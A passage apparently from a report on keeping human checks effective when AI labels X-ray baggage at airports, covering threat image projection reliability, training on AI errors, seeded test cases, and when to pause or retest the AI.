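In the first six months, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals need at least 0.8, which took 159 projections, and ideally 0.9, which took 357. The higher reliability matters because EU rules bar screeners with low scores from screening until they have retrained and passed a test. In the last six months, even 0.7 took 189 projections, because most screeners scored so high that they differed little. The airport could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the stored images.

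The scores do help predict how well screeners detect real threats. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score, the odds of finding the item were nearly 50% higher. However, hit rates were higher for projections than for covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of projections will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. Covert tests also cover hand searches, which projections cannot.

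Some projections look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners found something unrealistic in 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray but in only 8% of those onto bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then tested how much such flaws help screeners find the threats. Screeners' detection rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher when the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it. About one projection in six had this fault, so removing it would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

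There is less evidence that projections make screeners better at finding real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of screens contained one. Adding 50 test screens with a T and feedback helped students find more of the other Ts, with hardly any extra false alarms. But when students looked for two different letters, the test screens mainly helped them find the one that appeared more often in those screens. If the same is true of baggage, projecting mostly guns would do little to help screeners find an unusual bomb. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen. The two results are compatible, because Becker and colleagues compared test screens with no help at all.

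The machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosives detection, so their results describe screeners working without AI. When AI is in the workflow, a threat image projected after the AI has labelled the bag tests only whether the screener finds something the AI missed. In alarm-only review, the screener would never see that bag unless the system made an exception and showed it. To test whether screeners accept false alarms, the airport also has to add false alarms to harmless bags.

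The records also need attention. HSToday reports that GAO found TSA's data on X-ray operators incomplete for every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because airports could not upload results automatically.

Seeding test cases into live work is safe at a checkpoint because the worst likely result is a needless bag search. A seeded alarm in a school could bring armed police, and one in a targeting queue could lead to a strike. In schools and military targeting, test cases should be seeded only in exercises separate from the live system.

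### What training should include

Before US airport screeners may work, the law requires them to spend 40 hours in the classroom and 60 hours training on the job, and to pass certification tests, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). Meeting these requirements shows that someone has trained, but not that they can recognise when the AI's label is wrong.

Deciders should practise on the AI's typical errors, in roughly the forms they will meet at work. For the explosives detector, that means harmless items that trigger an alarm, explosives that don't, and bags where the alarm marks one item but there is a knife elsewhere. CASRA recommends clear instructions to inspect the whole image after every alarm, although its test did not measure whether such instructions help. Practice should also include many cases that the AI labels correctly, or trainees may learn to reject all its labels.

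Feedback should tell deciders whether they were right, whether the AI was right, and how each has done over many cases. Feedback on single cases was not enough for the factory inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiments.

Deciders also need regular practice without the AI. Someone who only confirms alarms gets little practice at searching an image from scratch, a skill they will need if the AI fails. It is unclear how quickly such skills fade in threat identification, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 results do not establish how working with AI affects skill retention. Unaided sessions are still worthwhile because they also provide up-to-date results for the person-alone arm.

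There is good evidence that training helps people find threats, but little evidence that it helps them judge the AI's labels. Sterchi (2017), in *How useful are assisted target recognition algorithms and training*, reports that computer-based training has repeatedly improved detection in X-ray images of passenger bags. The comparison of West Point cadets with the public does not isolate the effect of training.

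An organisation can test its own course by training a random half of its deciders first and comparing how often each half accepts wrong labels. To reliably detect a fall in that rate from 10% to 5%, it would need about 430 wrong labels for each half. A small pilot that finds no difference would therefore provide little evidence about whether the course works.

### When to pause or retest

A passing result applies only to the version of the AI, the group of people and the conditions that were tested. The commander or manager responsible should decide in advance which changes call for a new test.

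| Sign | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New software version or alarm threshold | The AI may make errors that nobody has practised on | Retest before use |
| New site, sensor, season or type of threat | Earlier test cases may no longer resemble the work | Retest on recent cases, and pause if no test covers the new conditions |
| Shrinking review times | Deciders may be more skilled, under pressure or no longer looking | Seed more wrong labels |
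| Sudden change in the alarm rate or override rate | The AI, the cases or the deciders may have changed | Check a sample of labels against known answers |
| Too many accepted wrong labels | The human check may be failing | Pause any use that could lead to irreversible action, then retrain and retest |
| Loss of a second source | Deciders can no longer check the label | Pause until someone restores it |

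Software updates are easy to overlook because they can arrive without training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn and colleagues) describes how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them an update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. Drivers received a written summary that they could ignore, but no training or certification.

Triggers based on seeded cases need enough cases to avoid constant false alarms. Suppose deciders normally accept 10% of wrong labels, and auditors seed 20 wrong labels a month. If four acceptances in a month trigger a retest, chance alone would trigger one in about 13% of months, or once or twice a year. If the true rate doubled to 20%, the same rule would catch it in any given month about 59% of the time. That may be acceptable when a retest takes an afternoon, but a rule that shuts down a checkpoint needs more seeded cases.

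Pausing the AI also requires a fallback. If the AI in the running example goes offline, a screener who used to review 585 flagged bags must review all 10,000. The airport therefore needs extra staff or fewer open lanes, and screeners who can still find a knife without the AI's help.
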